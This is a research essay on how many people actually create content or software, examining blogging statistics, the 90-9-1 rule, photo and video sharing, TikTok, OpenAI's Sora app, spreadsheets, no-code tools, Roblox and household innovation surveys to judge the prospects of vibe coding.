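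The best-known statistic about blogging came from the 2008 count. *Blogs Falling in an Empty Forest*, a New York Times article (Quenqua, 2009), concluded that 95% of blogs were "essentially abandoned", as quoted in Prowl Public Relations' *Blogs* (2009). That is a fair description of 7.4 million active blogs out of 133 million, but it makes people sound quicker to give up than they were, because abandoned blogs accumulate. If a million people are blogging at any time, and each gives up after a year and is replaced by someone new, then after 20 years there will be 20 million blogs, 95% of them abandoned, and still a million people blogging. One person may also have abandoned three blogs and kept a fourth.

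*State of the Blogosphere, April 2006 Part 2* (Sifry, 2006) reported that 55% of bloggers were still posting three months after they started. *Blogging Statistics and Demographics* (Arnold, 2009) summarises an earlier survey by the research firm Perseus, which estimated that people had abandoned about 2.7 million blogs. It estimated that some 1.1 million of these had no posts after the first day and that the rest had lasted 126 days on average. The optimistic case for vibe coding requires people to keep building for months after they first try it. Roughly half of new bloggers kept posting for three months, and far fewer can have continued for two years.

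The surveys and the blog counts are hard to reconcile. In early 2006 Pew found 12 million bloggers in the United States, while Technorati found only 3.9 million blogs worldwide that were updated weekly. Many of Pew's bloggers probably posted less than once a week, or on sites that Technorati didn't index. Pew would have counted them all, because it asked whether people "ever create or work on" an online journal.

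### The 90-9-1 rule

In *Participation Inequality* (2006), web usability consultant Jakob Nielsen described low participation as normal in online communities. He summed up the pattern as a 90-9-1 rule: 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% account for nearly all the activity.

Nielsen offered data on four cases, and none of them matches the 90-9-1 ratio, which people often quote as if somebody had measured it.

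The oldest was a study of more than two million messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. The busiest 3% of posters wrote 25% of the messages, and people who posted only once wrote 27%. The study didn't count people who read without posting, so the rule's 90% can't come from it. Posting was also much less concentrated than the rule implies.

For blogs, Nielsen divided 55 million blogs by 1.1 billion internet users and got 5%. He then inferred from the 1.6 million daily posts that about 0.1% of users posted every day. Connectedness (2008) gives the resulting split as 95-4.9-0.1. But he counted every abandoned blog as a participant, and 1.6 million posts a day could equally come from 11 million people who each post once a week. His evidence from Amazon was one book with thousands of sales and 12 reviews, and the 167,113 book reviews written by a few "top-100" reviewers.

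The rule is a rough, memorable way of saying that participation is lopsided. Nielsen wrote that participation "more or less" follows it, and he thought good design might get a site to 80-16-4. Later figures are also lopsided, but in different proportions. Social Media, Ethics, and Automation's *Power Users and Lurkers* cites a 2013 study of Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The study found that 75% of users asked only one question and only 8% answered more than five.

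Wikipedia was Nielsen's most extreme case. It had 68,000 active contributors, or 0.2% of its 32 million American visitors, and the 1,000 busiest made about two-thirds of the edits. The 0.2% figure is too high because he counted editors worldwide but only American readers. Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* describes more recent research by Matei and Britt, which found that the top 1% of editors wrote about 80% of the content. Matei says these leading editors drop back after a while and others take over. Reagle's *The elites and bourgeoisie* discusses earlier work which found that people who edited heavily in their first months usually carried on. Both could be true if keen editors stay for years and then leave.

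The small share of people who write for Wikipedia is a poor guide to how many want to write. An encyclopedia needs only one good article about a town, but one person's diary doesn't make another's unnecessary.

### Why a few blogs got most of the readers

Shirky's essay is about readers. Bloggers had been complaining that a small "A-list" got most of the traffic, and he argued that this would happen even if nobody sold out or played favourites.

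He imagined a thousand people each choosing their ten favourite blogs. If they all chose at random, most blogs would be about equally popular. But people influence one another. Alice chooses freely, Bob is slightly more likely to choose a blog that Alice chose, and Carmen is more likely to choose one that both of them chose. Blogs with an early lead therefore gain more readers, which produces a power law, a distribution in which a few blogs have enormous readerships and most have tiny ones.

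In the simplest version, the blog ranked Nth has 1/N as many readers as the leader. If the top blog has 1,000 readers, the second has 500 and the tenth has 100. The blog in the middle of the ranking has 20 readers if there are 100 blogs, but two if there are 1,000 blogs and the leader's audience stays the same. This is why Shirky expected inequality to get worse as more people took up blogging.

His own data were less extreme than the 1/N rule predicts. He measured a blog's popularity by the links it received from other blogs. Among 433 blogs, the top two had 5% of the links, compared with a predicted 23%, and the top 50 had half, compared with a predicted 68%. Links were still unevenly spread, even among these fairly prominent blogs, with a mean of 31 per blog and a median of 15.

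A power law of readership doesn't limit how many people write, and more blogs would only make the curve steeper. It does mean that most bloggers who hope for a large audience will be disappointed, and some will stop, though about half of the bloggers Pew surveyed were writing mainly for themselves. Shirky expected blogs with few readers to turn into conversation. He wrote that having three strangers read your essay is discouraging, but having your three closest friends read about your Saturday night feels like talking to them.

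### Status updates and comments

That conversation did take off, mostly on social networks. Amanda Lenhart, co-author of the 2006 survey, says in Pew Research Center's *Blogging among teens and young adults drops to half what it was* that status updates had replaced "macro-blogging" for many teenagers and adults. She also thought the move to Facebook might have contributed to the decline, because Facebook had no blogging tool. The line between blogging and social networking was never clear. In 2006 MySpace was one of the two most popular blogging sites among the adults Pew interviewed, so someone who moved from MySpace to Facebook could stop counting as a blogger while still telling the same friends the same things.

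How many people wrote online therefore depends on what counts. All of these figures are from Pew's 2010 report:

| Activity in 2009 | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a blog | Online adults | About 10% |
| Used Twitter or a similar service for status updates | Online adults | 19% |
| Used a social network | Online adults | 47% |
| Kept a blog | Online teenagers | 14% |
| Commented on friends' blogs within a social network | Online teenagers | About 38% |

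The last figure combines two Pew findings, that 73% of online teenagers used social networks and that 52% of those commented on friends' blogs there. The same calculation for 2006 gives about 42%. So the share of teenagers who wrote comments hardly changed, while the share who kept a blog halved.

The adult figures are harder to interpret because the 19% may include people who only read updates, and the 47% certainly includes people who had a profile but rarely posted. Arnold also complains that an earlier Pew estimate confused Twitter with social networks in general. The share of online adults who wrote something in public or for their friends in 2009 was probably between 19% and 47%, roughly two to five times the share who blogged. It may well have been a majority among people under 30, 72% of whom used social networks.

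More people wrote, but they didn't write equal amounts. *Is the 90/10 Rule Dead?* reports that the most active 10% of posters on X, formerly Twitter, produce 80% of the content. Measures of concentration like this one don't show how many people post.

About a tenth of online adults kept a blog when blogging was free and easy. Sceptics who cite this against mass software creation have a strong case if making software is like keeping up a publication, but a much weaker one if it can be like posting a status update, which takes a few seconds and already has an audience of friends. Photo-sharing apps soon made posting even easier, since people could post without writing anything.

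## Did photo sharing and short video turn most users into creators?

Photo sharing did turn most internet users into creators, at least in a weak sense. Pew Research Center's *Photo and Video Sharing Grow Online* (2013) reports a telephone survey of 1,000 American adults, 852 of whom used the internet. Of those 852, 54% had posted photos or videos they had taken themselves, up from 46% of internet users a year earlier. Counting those offline, roughly 46% of all adults had posted, compared with the 5% or 6% who blogged in early 2006.

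Pew found that 47% of internet users had reposted images they found online, fewer than had posted their own, and that 38% had done neither. These figures are far from the 90-9-1 rule. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, from his technology business newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson describes the rule as 1% of users creating, 9% editing or distributing what the 1% create, and the other 90% doing neither. If that were right, far more people would repost other people's pictures than post their own.

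The survey set a low bar, though, because it counted anyone who had posted a single picture on Facebook as a creator, the same as someone who posted every day. Pew didn't report how many pictures people posted or who could see them, so the survey shows that a high share of people took part, but not whether a small share of them posted most of the pictures.

In 2013 only 18% of mobile phone owners, or about 17% of adults, used Instagram, so at least 29% of adults must have posted pictures without it. In a passage that Stratechery quotes, M.G. Siegler, an early investor in the video app Vine, argues that Instagram's filters persuaded people they had a talent for photography, whether or not they did, and so everyone posted. That may be true of Instagram's users, but it doesn't explain why the others posted.

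A likelier explanation is that people were already taking pictures. They photographed their children and holidays long before they could post anything. When smartphones, which 58% of Americans owned by 2013, put the camera and the internet in the same device, posting a photo took only one small extra step. Half as many internet users had posted a video (26%) as a photo (52%), even though a smartphone records both. Nearly everyone who had posted a video had also posted a photo.

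### From public posts to private messages

Since then, people have moved much of their sharing out of public view. The best evidence comes from an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, brought in 2020 against the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now called Meta. The FTC accused the company of monopolising apps that people use to keep up with friends. Meta replied that its apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube for attention, and the judge agreed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes how Americans use Facebook and Instagram.

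| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |
| Change in friends' share of time over two years | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Change in the share of time spent on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |

The table measures what people watch, so it doesn't show whether ordinary people have stopped posting. Reels are short videos, nearly all by strangers, that an algorithm picks for each viewer. If someone who used to spend ten minutes a day looking only at friends' pictures adds 50 minutes of Reels, their friends' share of the time falls from 100% to 17%, even though those friends post as much as before.

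The court separately found that users have become "far less likely to post publicly" and mostly share things by private message, either inside the apps or by text. Meta had an interest in this finding, because it made Facebook and Instagram look less like places for friends. But the evidence includes an Instagram document that the FTC itself put forward, in which staff worried that they were running out of posts by friends and family to show people. The opinion doesn't give the share of users who still post publicly, so Instagram's current participation rate remains unclear.

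The court gave six reasons for the change in how people use the apps, and three of them help to explain why people stopped posting:

- Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and group chats came with it. People often preferred to text a few close friends than to broadcast to 1,000 acquaintances.
- Friend lists went stale. After ten years on Facebook, a user's audience included people from summer camp and somebody they met once at a party.
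- Social norms turned against public posting.

The other reasons were faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation algorithms and the arrival of TikTok. These mainly explain why people watch more videos by strangers. The two changes also reinforced each other. As friends posted less, Meta had to fill the feed with strangers' videos.

Thomas Dimson, who spent about seven years at Instagram and wrote its original ranking algorithm, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that the design of a feed can affect how much people post. Instagram at first showed the newest posts first, which rewarded whoever posted most. If National Geographic posted 20 times in a day and your friend posted one picture of a coffee, you might never scroll far enough to see the coffee. When Instagram began ranking posts by how much each user would care about them, people saw more posts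 from their friends. According to Dimson, they also posted more, because the pictures they saw looked like ones they could have taken. Later, posts from strangers and pressure to sell advertising had the opposite effect.

Dimson gives no numbers, and he was promoting a rival app when he said that getting people to create on Instagram is "impossible". But his account fits the court's findings, and it suggests that the share of people who post publicly depends partly on who they expect will see their posts and on whose posts they see.

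Stories, which disappear after 24 hours, fall somewhere between a public post and a private message. A picture texted to six relatives is more private still and appears in none of these figures. The sender has made and shared something, as they might have done on Facebook in 2013, but anyone judging from Instagram's feed would count them as a spectator. Public feeds therefore make people look more passive than they are. App store counts leave out personal software in the same way.

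### TikTok

Siegler once hoped that Vine, which let people record a few seconds of video by tapping the screen, would do for video what Instagram had done for photos. Instead, Vine became a network of "really talented amateurs" inventing a new kind of comedy. TikTok later made the format hugely popular, in a service well suited to passive watching. The court noted that more than 170 million Americans a month were using TikTok by the start of 2025, and that they spent over 70% of their time there on a feed of videos that an algorithm chose for them.

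About half of American adults who use TikTok have posted a video there. *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024) reports on a Pew survey of 2,745 American adults who used TikTok in August 2023. Pew asked for their usernames, which 869 of them gave, and used software to collect what was visible on their accounts. Of these 869 users, 52% had posted at least one video, and 40% had at least one that anyone could see.

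Pew couldn't see the videos on private accounts, so it assumed that a private account had posted one if the account had ever received a like. This method would have missed people whose private videos had no likes and anyone who had deleted all their videos, so the 52% may be slightly low. It could also be too high or too low if the third of respondents who shared a username post more or less than the rest.

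About a third of American adults used TikTok at the time, so roughly 17% of all adults had posted a video there and 13% had posted one publicly. More than half of adults aged 18 to 34 used TikTok, and about 29% of that age group had posted. These rates are much higher than blogging ever reached, but the comparison overstates the gap, because Pew asked bloggers whether they kept a blog, while anyone who posted a single video in 2019 counts as a TikTok poster. The median poster had put up six public videos since opening the account. Someone who posted six videos over two years would be missing from a monthly count of posters in at least 18 of the 24 months.

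The study's most quoted finding is that the most active 25% of users made 98% of the public videos. It sounds like proof that a small elite makes everything, but much of it follows from the fact that 60% of users had no public videos at all. Take 100 typical users who have made 1,000 public videos between them:

| Users | Public videos | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 most active | 980 | 39 |
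| The next 15 | 20 | 1.3 |
| The other 60 | 0 | 0 |

Forty people in this group have posted publicly. If all forty had posted equally often, the top 25 would still have made 25/40, or 62.5%, of the videos. The actual figure of 98% shows that posting is very uneven, but a quarter of users is still a large group. In a country where a third of adults use TikTok, it is about 8% of the adult population. The 98% figure also doesn't show how uneven posting is within the top quarter, where a handful of people might have made most of the videos or hundreds might have made a few dozen each.

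Bestvater found no significant differences in posting on TikTok by gender, education or political affiliation, and users aged 35 to 49 were about as likely to have posted as those under 35. People who post therefore don't look like a particular kind of person, which is how sceptics about vibe coding tend to describe makers. Posters did use TikTok more intensively in other ways. They typically followed 246 accounts, compared with 63 for users who had never posted, and 48% had written a profile bio, compared with 10%.

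Very few posters had much of an audience. The median poster had 103 followers and had received 149 likes in total. If most people posted to become famous, nearly all of them failed, which may be one reason so many stopped after a few videos. But the survey didn't ask why people posted or stopped, and some may have wanted only to share a few videos with a small audience.

YouTube, on which Acharya bases his forecast for software, is harder to assess. It holds billions of videos, but that total doesn't show how many people uploaded them, just as a count of commits doesn't show how many people use GitHub. Adding up the creators on different platforms would count people more than once, because, as the court observed, the same people often post the same videos to YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. In Pew's 2013 survey, only 26% of American internet users had posted a video of their own on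 any site, so the share who had posted one on YouTube by then can't have been much higher and was probably a good deal lower.

### Sora

A TikTok video usually requires someone to hold a camera, perform or find something worth filming, and do some editing. OpenAI's Sora app required none of this. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the app's release on September 30, 2025, along with a new model that could generate video with matching dialogue and sound effects. Users typed a description and got back a short clip. A feature called cameo let them record themselves once for a few seconds and then appear in any scene they or their friends described. Users could also alter one another's clips. The feed contained only AI-generated video.

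Sora came close to testing the optimists' first premise, that a lack of skill and money stops most people from making things. Within days of the launch, Thompson asked whether the 90-9-1 rule was "a law of the universe" or a result of how hard it had been to create. He had at first called Sora a parlour trick and preferred Vibes, a feed of AI videos that Meta had launched a few days earlier and that was mainly for watching. Then Sora beat Vibes in the App Store charts, and people who loved Sora told him they were spending hours making clips.

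Thompson decided that his own tastes had misled him. He writes articles and records podcasts all week, so he wants to watch something when he picks up his phone to relax. People with other jobs might feel differently. Sceptics complain that people in Silicon Valley who make things overestimate how much everyone else wants to, but Thompson thought he had underestimated it.

The first figures seemed to prove him right. TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive and the head of the Sora team, reports that the app had nearly 2 million weekly users after about ten days and that 70% of them were creating. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said in the Sequoia Capital interview that almost everyone who got past the invitation screen made a video on their first day. When people came back, they made something about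 70% of the time, and 30% of people posted to the public feed. Users were generating almost 7 million videos a day.

No earlier platform had reported anything like this, but the numbers need careful interpretation. The people counted had obtained invitations to an app for making videos, so we would expect them to try making one. And if users create 70% of the time they come back, that doesn't mean 70% of users create. If two enthusiasts made 70 return visits between them and created something every time, while thirty other people each came back once just to watch, users would have created on 70% of the 100 visits, but only two of the 32 people, or 6%, would have created on any of them. The real gap was surely smaller, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to calculate it.

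The daily total of 7 million is a count of videos, not people. Dimson, who had moved to OpenAI and worked on the app, said he alone had publicly posted about 11,000 videos.

The 70% figure leaves out people who gave up on Sora, which is its most serious problem. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that under 8% of Sora's users were still active 30 days after installing it, compared with over 30% for the best consumer apps. By then, people had downloaded Sora more than 12 million times.

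Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate for a typical group of 1,000 new users. Nearly all of them made a video on the first day. Thirty days later, fewer than 80 still opened the app. If 70% of those were still creating, at most 56 creators remained, or less than 6% of the original group.

The share of users still active on day 30 may have been even lower. RCTV's blog post *Sora shutdown* gives Sensor Tower's figures as 2% on day 7 and 1% on day 30. It attributes the data to Olivia Moore, who co-wrote the a16z review that put the day-30 figure at "sub-8%". The two day-30 figures could describe people who joined at different times, but the review is the more direct source, so its higher figure is the better one to use. By either figure, the great majority of users left within a month.

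Estimates of how many people used Sora also vary. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the app reached about a million users, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. The figures are compatible if the Journal's are for daily users, since an app can have many more monthly users than daily ones. New downloads fell from 3.33 million in November to 1.13 million in February, according to RCTV.

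OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and OpenAI wanted to focus on business customers as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. The Decoder reports that OpenAI moved the computing power to coding, agents and business products. The app and website shut down on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information later reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that the company was planning to bring it back.

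Sora's closure is weak evidence that people don't want to make videos. Sora cost OpenAI about a million dollars a day, or roughly two dollars for each of its remaining 500,000 users. Instagram can afford users who post once a month for an audience of ten because storing a photo costs it almost nothing. OpenAI couldn't afford such users on Sora, and Altman had anticipated the problem soon after launch. He wrote in a blog post, quoted in Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, that people were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected and that "a lot of videos are being generated for very small audiences." Advertising pays for videos that many people watch, but it can't easily pay for millions of videos made for a few viewers each.

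People also kept making AI videos with other tools. Kling, a Chinese video generator, had 7.8 million monthly users in March 2026, well ahead of Sora, and its weekly users rose by 4% in the week after OpenAI's announcement, according to Bloomberg. Moore and Moore had already concluded that Sora was doing well as a creative tool but badly as a social app.

The RCTV post argues that people need a video generator for a particular project and have no reason to open it between projects. Someone who makes a birthday video for a friend every three months would count as lost in the 30-day retention figures, even though they have found a lasting use for the tool. Those figures are a fair test of a social network, which depends on people coming back, but a harsh test of a tool people use occasionally. However, Sora's builders presented it as a social network and took its high rate of creation as a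 sign that it was working. If large numbers of people had developed a lasting desire to make videos for fun, more than 8% should still have been using it after a month.

### Why the rates differ

Nobody has measured all these platforms in the same way, and several have a participation rate but no measure of concentration.

| Platform | Who is in the count | Participation rate | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
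| Photos and videos on any site, 2013 | US adult internet users | 54% had posted their own | Not measured |
| Videos on any site, 2013 | US adult internet users | 26% had posted their own | Not measured |
| Instagram, 2025 | US users | No figure, but public posting has fallen | An "extreme power law", according to Dimson, with no figure |
| TikTok, 2023 | US adult users | 52% had ever posted, 40% publicly | Top 25% made 98% of public videos |
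| Sora, first weeks | People with an invitation | Almost 100% on the first day | Not published |
| Sora, after a month | People who had installed it | Under 6%, estimated from retention | Not published |

Effort explains part of the pattern. In 2013, twice as many people had posted photos as had posted videos, which take more work to make. Sora required only a typed sentence, and nearly everyone who opened it made something right away, while almost half of TikTok's adult users had never posted, though they could have for years. But low effort seems to affect whether people try a tool much more than whether they keep using it, since Sora was the easiest of these tools to use and lost its users fastest.

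Exposure to strangers also matters, because many people choose a private audience over a public one whenever they have the choice. Nearly a quarter of TikTok's posters had no public videos. On Sora, far more people made clips than posted them to the feed, and on Facebook and Instagram, people moved their sharing into messages even though posting publicly was as easy as ever. A platform that requires people to post publicly will get fewer creators than one that lets them share with friends or keep their work private.

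People gave up on Sora even though making a clip was easy and showing it to strangers was optional, so neither effort nor exposure explains it. The difference between Sora and photography may be whether people wanted what they made for its own sake. Parents want photographs of their children even if nobody else sees them, and they keep taking more as the children grow. Few people already wanted a clip of themselves riding a dragon, and though it is funny the first time and perhaps the fifth, its maker then needs a new idea.

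This explanation is the least certain, because photographs were also easy to make and usually went to friends, and no survey has separated the three influences. But it fits what happened to Sora better than the others do. If most vibe coded apps are like Sora clips, people will make one, show it to their friends and stop, but if more of them are like family photographs, which people want regardless of the audience, a large share of the public could keep making them. Household budgets are also useful without an audience, and people were building their own in spreadsheets long before AI could write code.

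## What happened when earlier tools let non-programmers build software?

A household budget in a spreadsheet is a program, even if its owner would never call it one. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, defines a program as a set of specifications that can take different inputs and that a computer can carry out. A teacher who types =AVERAGE(B2:F2) into a spreadsheet to average a pupil's marks has written one, because the computer recalculates the average whenever a mark changes, and she can copy the formula down the column for the rest of the class. Averaging the same marks on a calculator would give her only a single result. If she adds a rule that shows "resit" whenever the average falls below 50, she has written a conditional, a basic part of nearly every programming language.

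She is an end-user programmer, someone who programs to get their own work done but isn't a professional programmer. In *Spreadsheets were the original agentic coding*, the blogger ddrake argues that people like her began building software over 40 years ago, when VisiCalc brought spreadsheets to personal computers. They could add up a list of numbers with one short formula, whereas in the programming language C they would have had to write code that read a file, turned its text into numbers and went through them one at a time.

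Ko and colleagues' definition is so broad that it also covers people who set a video recorder in advance or write a rule to sort their email. By that definition, most people in rich countries were making software before the web existed. Spreadsheets are a more useful comparison for vibe coding, because someone who builds one has to decide what to calculate and which data to use.

### Why people write formulas

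For *The spreadsheet interface*, Nardi and Miller (1990) interviewed eleven spreadsheet users at home and at work. They concluded that the biggest advantage of spreadsheets was "not cognitive but motivational". After a few hours, people had a simple program that worked on a problem they cared about. Many had no training in programming and no interest in computers for their own sake.

Beginners needed to understand only that a cell holds a value and that a formula relates some cells to others. Most of those interviewed used fewer than ten functions. Jennifer, an accountant in the study, had used spreadsheets for about five years and could write conditionals inside conditionals, but she hadn't yet learned how to repeat an operation over a block of cells. In an ordinary programming language, that gap would have stopped her from doing much.

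Another user, Jeremy, had to produce business plans for joint ventures with foreign companies. Programmers were available, but he found it easier to build the spreadsheets himself than to keep telling somebody what he wanted. He would think he had finished, then look at the table and see that he had forgotten something. Other users also began with only a vague goal, such as working out how much house they could afford, and discovered which numbers mattered as they worked.

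This weakens Westenberg's objection that most people can't describe the software they want. Jeremy couldn't have described his at the start either, but he had a business plan to write and could see from the columns on the screen what was missing. A vibe coder can also try something and correct it, but usually sees only the finished screen, not the calculations behind it.

Nardi and Miller interviewed people who already used spreadsheets, so their findings help explain why people kept using them but not how many would start.

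### How many Americans programmed at work

In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million end-user programmers by 2005, and other writers repeated the number for years. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) traced the number to its source in *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*. Boehm had started with the total number of computer users, then used undocumented judgement to estimate how many of them programmed and to allow for rising computer use. A technical report on the same work, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, concluded that the 55 million were business computer users, whether or not they programmed.

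They replaced Boehm's adjustments with survey data and official employment projections, and estimated the size of each group of users separately for 2012. As a check, the middle column below shows figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Type of computer activity at work by selected characteristics, October 2003*.

| Americans who, at work | October 2003, survey | 2012, projection |
|---|---|---|
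| Used a computer | 77.0 million | 90 million |
| Used spreadsheets or databases | 49.4 million | Over 55 million |
| Said they did programming | 12.6 million | Over 13 million |
| Were professional programmers | Not in this survey | Under 3 million |

About 220 million Americans were 16 or over in 2003, so roughly 22% of them used spreadsheets or databases at work and 6% said they programmed there. That 6% is close to the share of adults who kept a blog in early 2006.

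Neither figure measures exactly how many people made software. Many people who use a spreadsheet only type numbers into one that a colleague built, which is why Scaffidi and colleagues called the 55 million "potential" end-user programmers. The programming figure comes from a survey question that recorded only whether people named programming as one of the things they used a computer for at work, according to IPUMS CPS's *CIWPROG*, which documents the question. Among workers over 25 who used a computer and had no education beyond high school, 12% said yes. Some of them may have written formulas or database queries, and others may have been setting up a machine.

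In a survey by Spain's statistics office, INE, 41.1% of people had used a spreadsheet, 19.8% had used advanced spreadsheet functions, and 8.9% had written code in a programming language. About half of the spreadsheet users had therefore gone beyond the basics. If the same was true of Americans who used spreadsheets or databases at work in 2003, some 24 million of them did so, or about 11% of those aged 16 and over. This estimate is rough because it applies a Spanish ratio to Americans, and "advanced functions" may not match formula-writing exactly. Even so, it suggests that spreadsheets brought a form of programming to several times as many people as ever programmed for a living, but not to a majority.

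Many spreadsheet users also had little choice. An accountant who builds a spreadsheet because her employer wants the figures isn't showing the kind of demand that Acharya and other optimists predict. Spreadsheets are good evidence that ordinary people can program when they need to, but weaker evidence that they will do it without being asked.

### Fourth-generation languages, HyperCard and Visual Basic

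Fourth-generation languages also promised to open up programming to more people. They let people state what they wanted from a database, such as a list of customers who owed more than $100, without specifying each step of the search. In *AI-Powered Development*, Seitz (2025) recalls that these languages were "the latest rage" when he became a programmer in the early 1990s, and that people had expected them to replace traditional programming. He says mainstream languages absorbed them instead, and a great many new applications followed. This is one programmer's recollection, but it describes a case where the amount of software grew because existing programmers could produce more.

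HyperCard came closer to what app builders now offer. Apple released it in 1987 and included it free with new Macintosh computers. People drew "cards" on the screen, added buttons and text, and could write instructions in a language that resembled English. Teachers used it to make lessons, hobbyists used it to make games, and the bestselling game Myst began as a set of HyperCard cards. In 1990, Nardi and Miller listed it among the tools with large numbers of users. But those users included people who only opened what others had made, so neither the number of users nor the free distribution shows how many people built anything. Apple stopped selling HyperCard in 2004, after the web had replaced it for many uses.

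Microsoft launched Visual Basic in 1991. It let people draw a window with the mouse and write code only for what each button should do. It became very popular, largely because professional programmers adopted it for business software. Microsoft also put a version in Excel, where users can write macros, small programs that carry out a series of steps.

Macros are a useful comparison with formulas because both come in the same program, at no extra cost, for people who already have work to do. Before Excel had Visual Basic, Nardi and Miller noted that far fewer people used spreadsheets' macro languages than used formulas. They concluded that general programming languages were the wrong tool for people with a specific task and no interest in computers. Vibe coding avoids part of this problem because the user doesn't have to learn the language the model writes in.

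### No-code and the citizen developer

In the 2010s, companies began selling "no-code" tools, which let people assemble an app from ready-made parts, and "low-code" tools, which need a little programming. Their marketing often described a "citizen developer", an employee outside the IT department who builds apps for colleagues.

Forecasts about these tools often didn't cover how many non-programmers would build software. In 2021 the research firm Gartner predicted that 70% of organisations' new applications would use low-code or no-code tools by 2025, up from under 25% in 2020. Professional developers could make that prediction come true by switching tools, even if nobody else built any software.

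Vendors' figures have a similar weakness. Microsoft told investors in 2024 that its Power Platform, a set of low-code tools, had 48 million monthly users. That total doesn't separate people who build apps from people who only use them. If one employee builds a form for booking holidays and 500 colleagues fill it in, all 501 count as users.

Boehm's forecast of 55 million shows how easily the meaning of such numbers can change. Kase (2009), in *Experience Factors and Tool Use in End-User Web Development*, still described it as a prediction of how many people would be doing programming-like tasks. The forecast was fairly close to the 49 million people who used spreadsheets or databases at work in 2003, but it was more than four times the number who said they programmed. Forecasts of citizen developers also need to be checked against the number of people who say they program, which can't be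 determined from the share of apps built with a tool or from its monthly users.

### Scratch and Roblox

Children have had easy programming tools for years. Scratch, which the MIT Media Lab released in 2007, lets them make games and animations by snapping coloured blocks together and see immediately what each change does. Many first use it at school, so the number of children with accounts partly reflects what teachers assign.

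Roblox is a better guide to what young people choose to do. Its users play games made by other users, and the building tools are free. According to Roblox's *2026 Proxy Statement and 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an average of 127 million people used it each day in 2025, for about 2.7 hours each, and the company paid creators more than $1.5 billion. The top 1,000 creators earned an average of $1.3 million that year, according to PYMNTS's *Roblox Posts Breakout Q4 After Chasing Older Core Gaming Market*. Together they would have earned about $1.3 billion, or around 85% of what Roblox paid creators.

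These figures cover earnings, so they don't measure how many people build. A child who makes an obstacle course for three friends earns next to nothing. But even a million such makers would equal less than 1% of the number of daily players, so Roblox could have a great many young programmers even if nearly everyone on it just plays.

Games suit this arrangement well because one good game can serve millions of players, but nobody outside a family is likely to build a tool for that family's unusual needs.

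### Things people make for themselves

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, has spent decades studying people who invent or alter products because they need them. For *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2010), von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers surveyed 1,173 British adults by telephone. They asked whether people had created or modified any software or physical product in the previous three years, and then asked for details.

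At first, 365 people (31%) said yes. The researchers excluded anything made for a job, anything the person knew they could have bought, and anything that involved nothing new, such as installing a manufacturer's software update. That left 104 people. After adjusting for too many men and graduates in the sample, the researchers estimated that 6.1% of British adults had made or modified a product for themselves, with a margin of error of 4.7% to 7.5%.

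One person attached a large metal hook to a fishing rod to pull down the tops of trees for trimming. Another coloured the two halves of a clock face so that a child could tell "past" from "to". Someone else reprogrammed a GPS device to suit their tastes.

Later surveys used the same basic approach, and von Hippel collects the results in *Evidence for Free Innovation*.

| Country | Adults surveyed | Made or modified a product in three years |
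|---|---|---|
| UK | 1,173 | 6.1% |
| Canada | 2,021 | 5.6% |
| Finland | 993 | 5.4% |
| US | 1,992 | 5.2% |
| Japan | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| South Korea | 10,821 | 1.5% |

The American, Japanese and South Korean surveys were online and the others were by telephone, which may account for some of the differences. Still, in five of the six countries the share was between about one adult in 27 and one in 16. Sichel and von Hippel (2021), in *Household Innovation and R&D*, estimate that American households' spending on such projects in 2017, including the value of their time, was more than 11% of what private businesses spent on research and development.

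Software made up 14% of the British projects, so for roughly 0.9% of adults, the latest thing they had made for themselves was a program or a change to one.

The 6.1% is too low as an estimate of how many people make things, because the researchers were looking for inventions. They removed 155 people only because they knew they could have bought something equivalent. Someone who vibe codes a to-do list app has made software, even though many such apps already exist. Including all 155 would have raised the raw share from 8.9% to 22%, which is perhaps 15% after a similar adjustment for who was interviewed. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the 155 would have failed the later check.

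The surveys are useful here because they count what people made whether or not anyone else used it. A count of products in shops would have missed most of what British makers invented. Only 33% of these makers had shared the details of their latest project with anyone, and as far as they knew, other people had adopted 17% of the projects. So about 1% of adults had made something that another person adopted, while six times as many had made something for their own use.

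Makers seem open to sharing their work. In the Finnish survey, 84% were willing to give their designs to at least some people for free. But they already had what they wanted, and finding other users would have been extra work.

Von Hippel and the economist Carliss Baldwin express this as an inequality. A project is worth doing if

v > d + c + u + t

where v is its value to the maker, d is the cost of designing it, c the cost of communicating with other people about it, u the cost of producing it and t the cost of arranging sales. Someone working alone for their own benefit has no need to communicate or sell, and software costs almost nothing to copy, which leaves v > d. The number of other users doesn't come into it.

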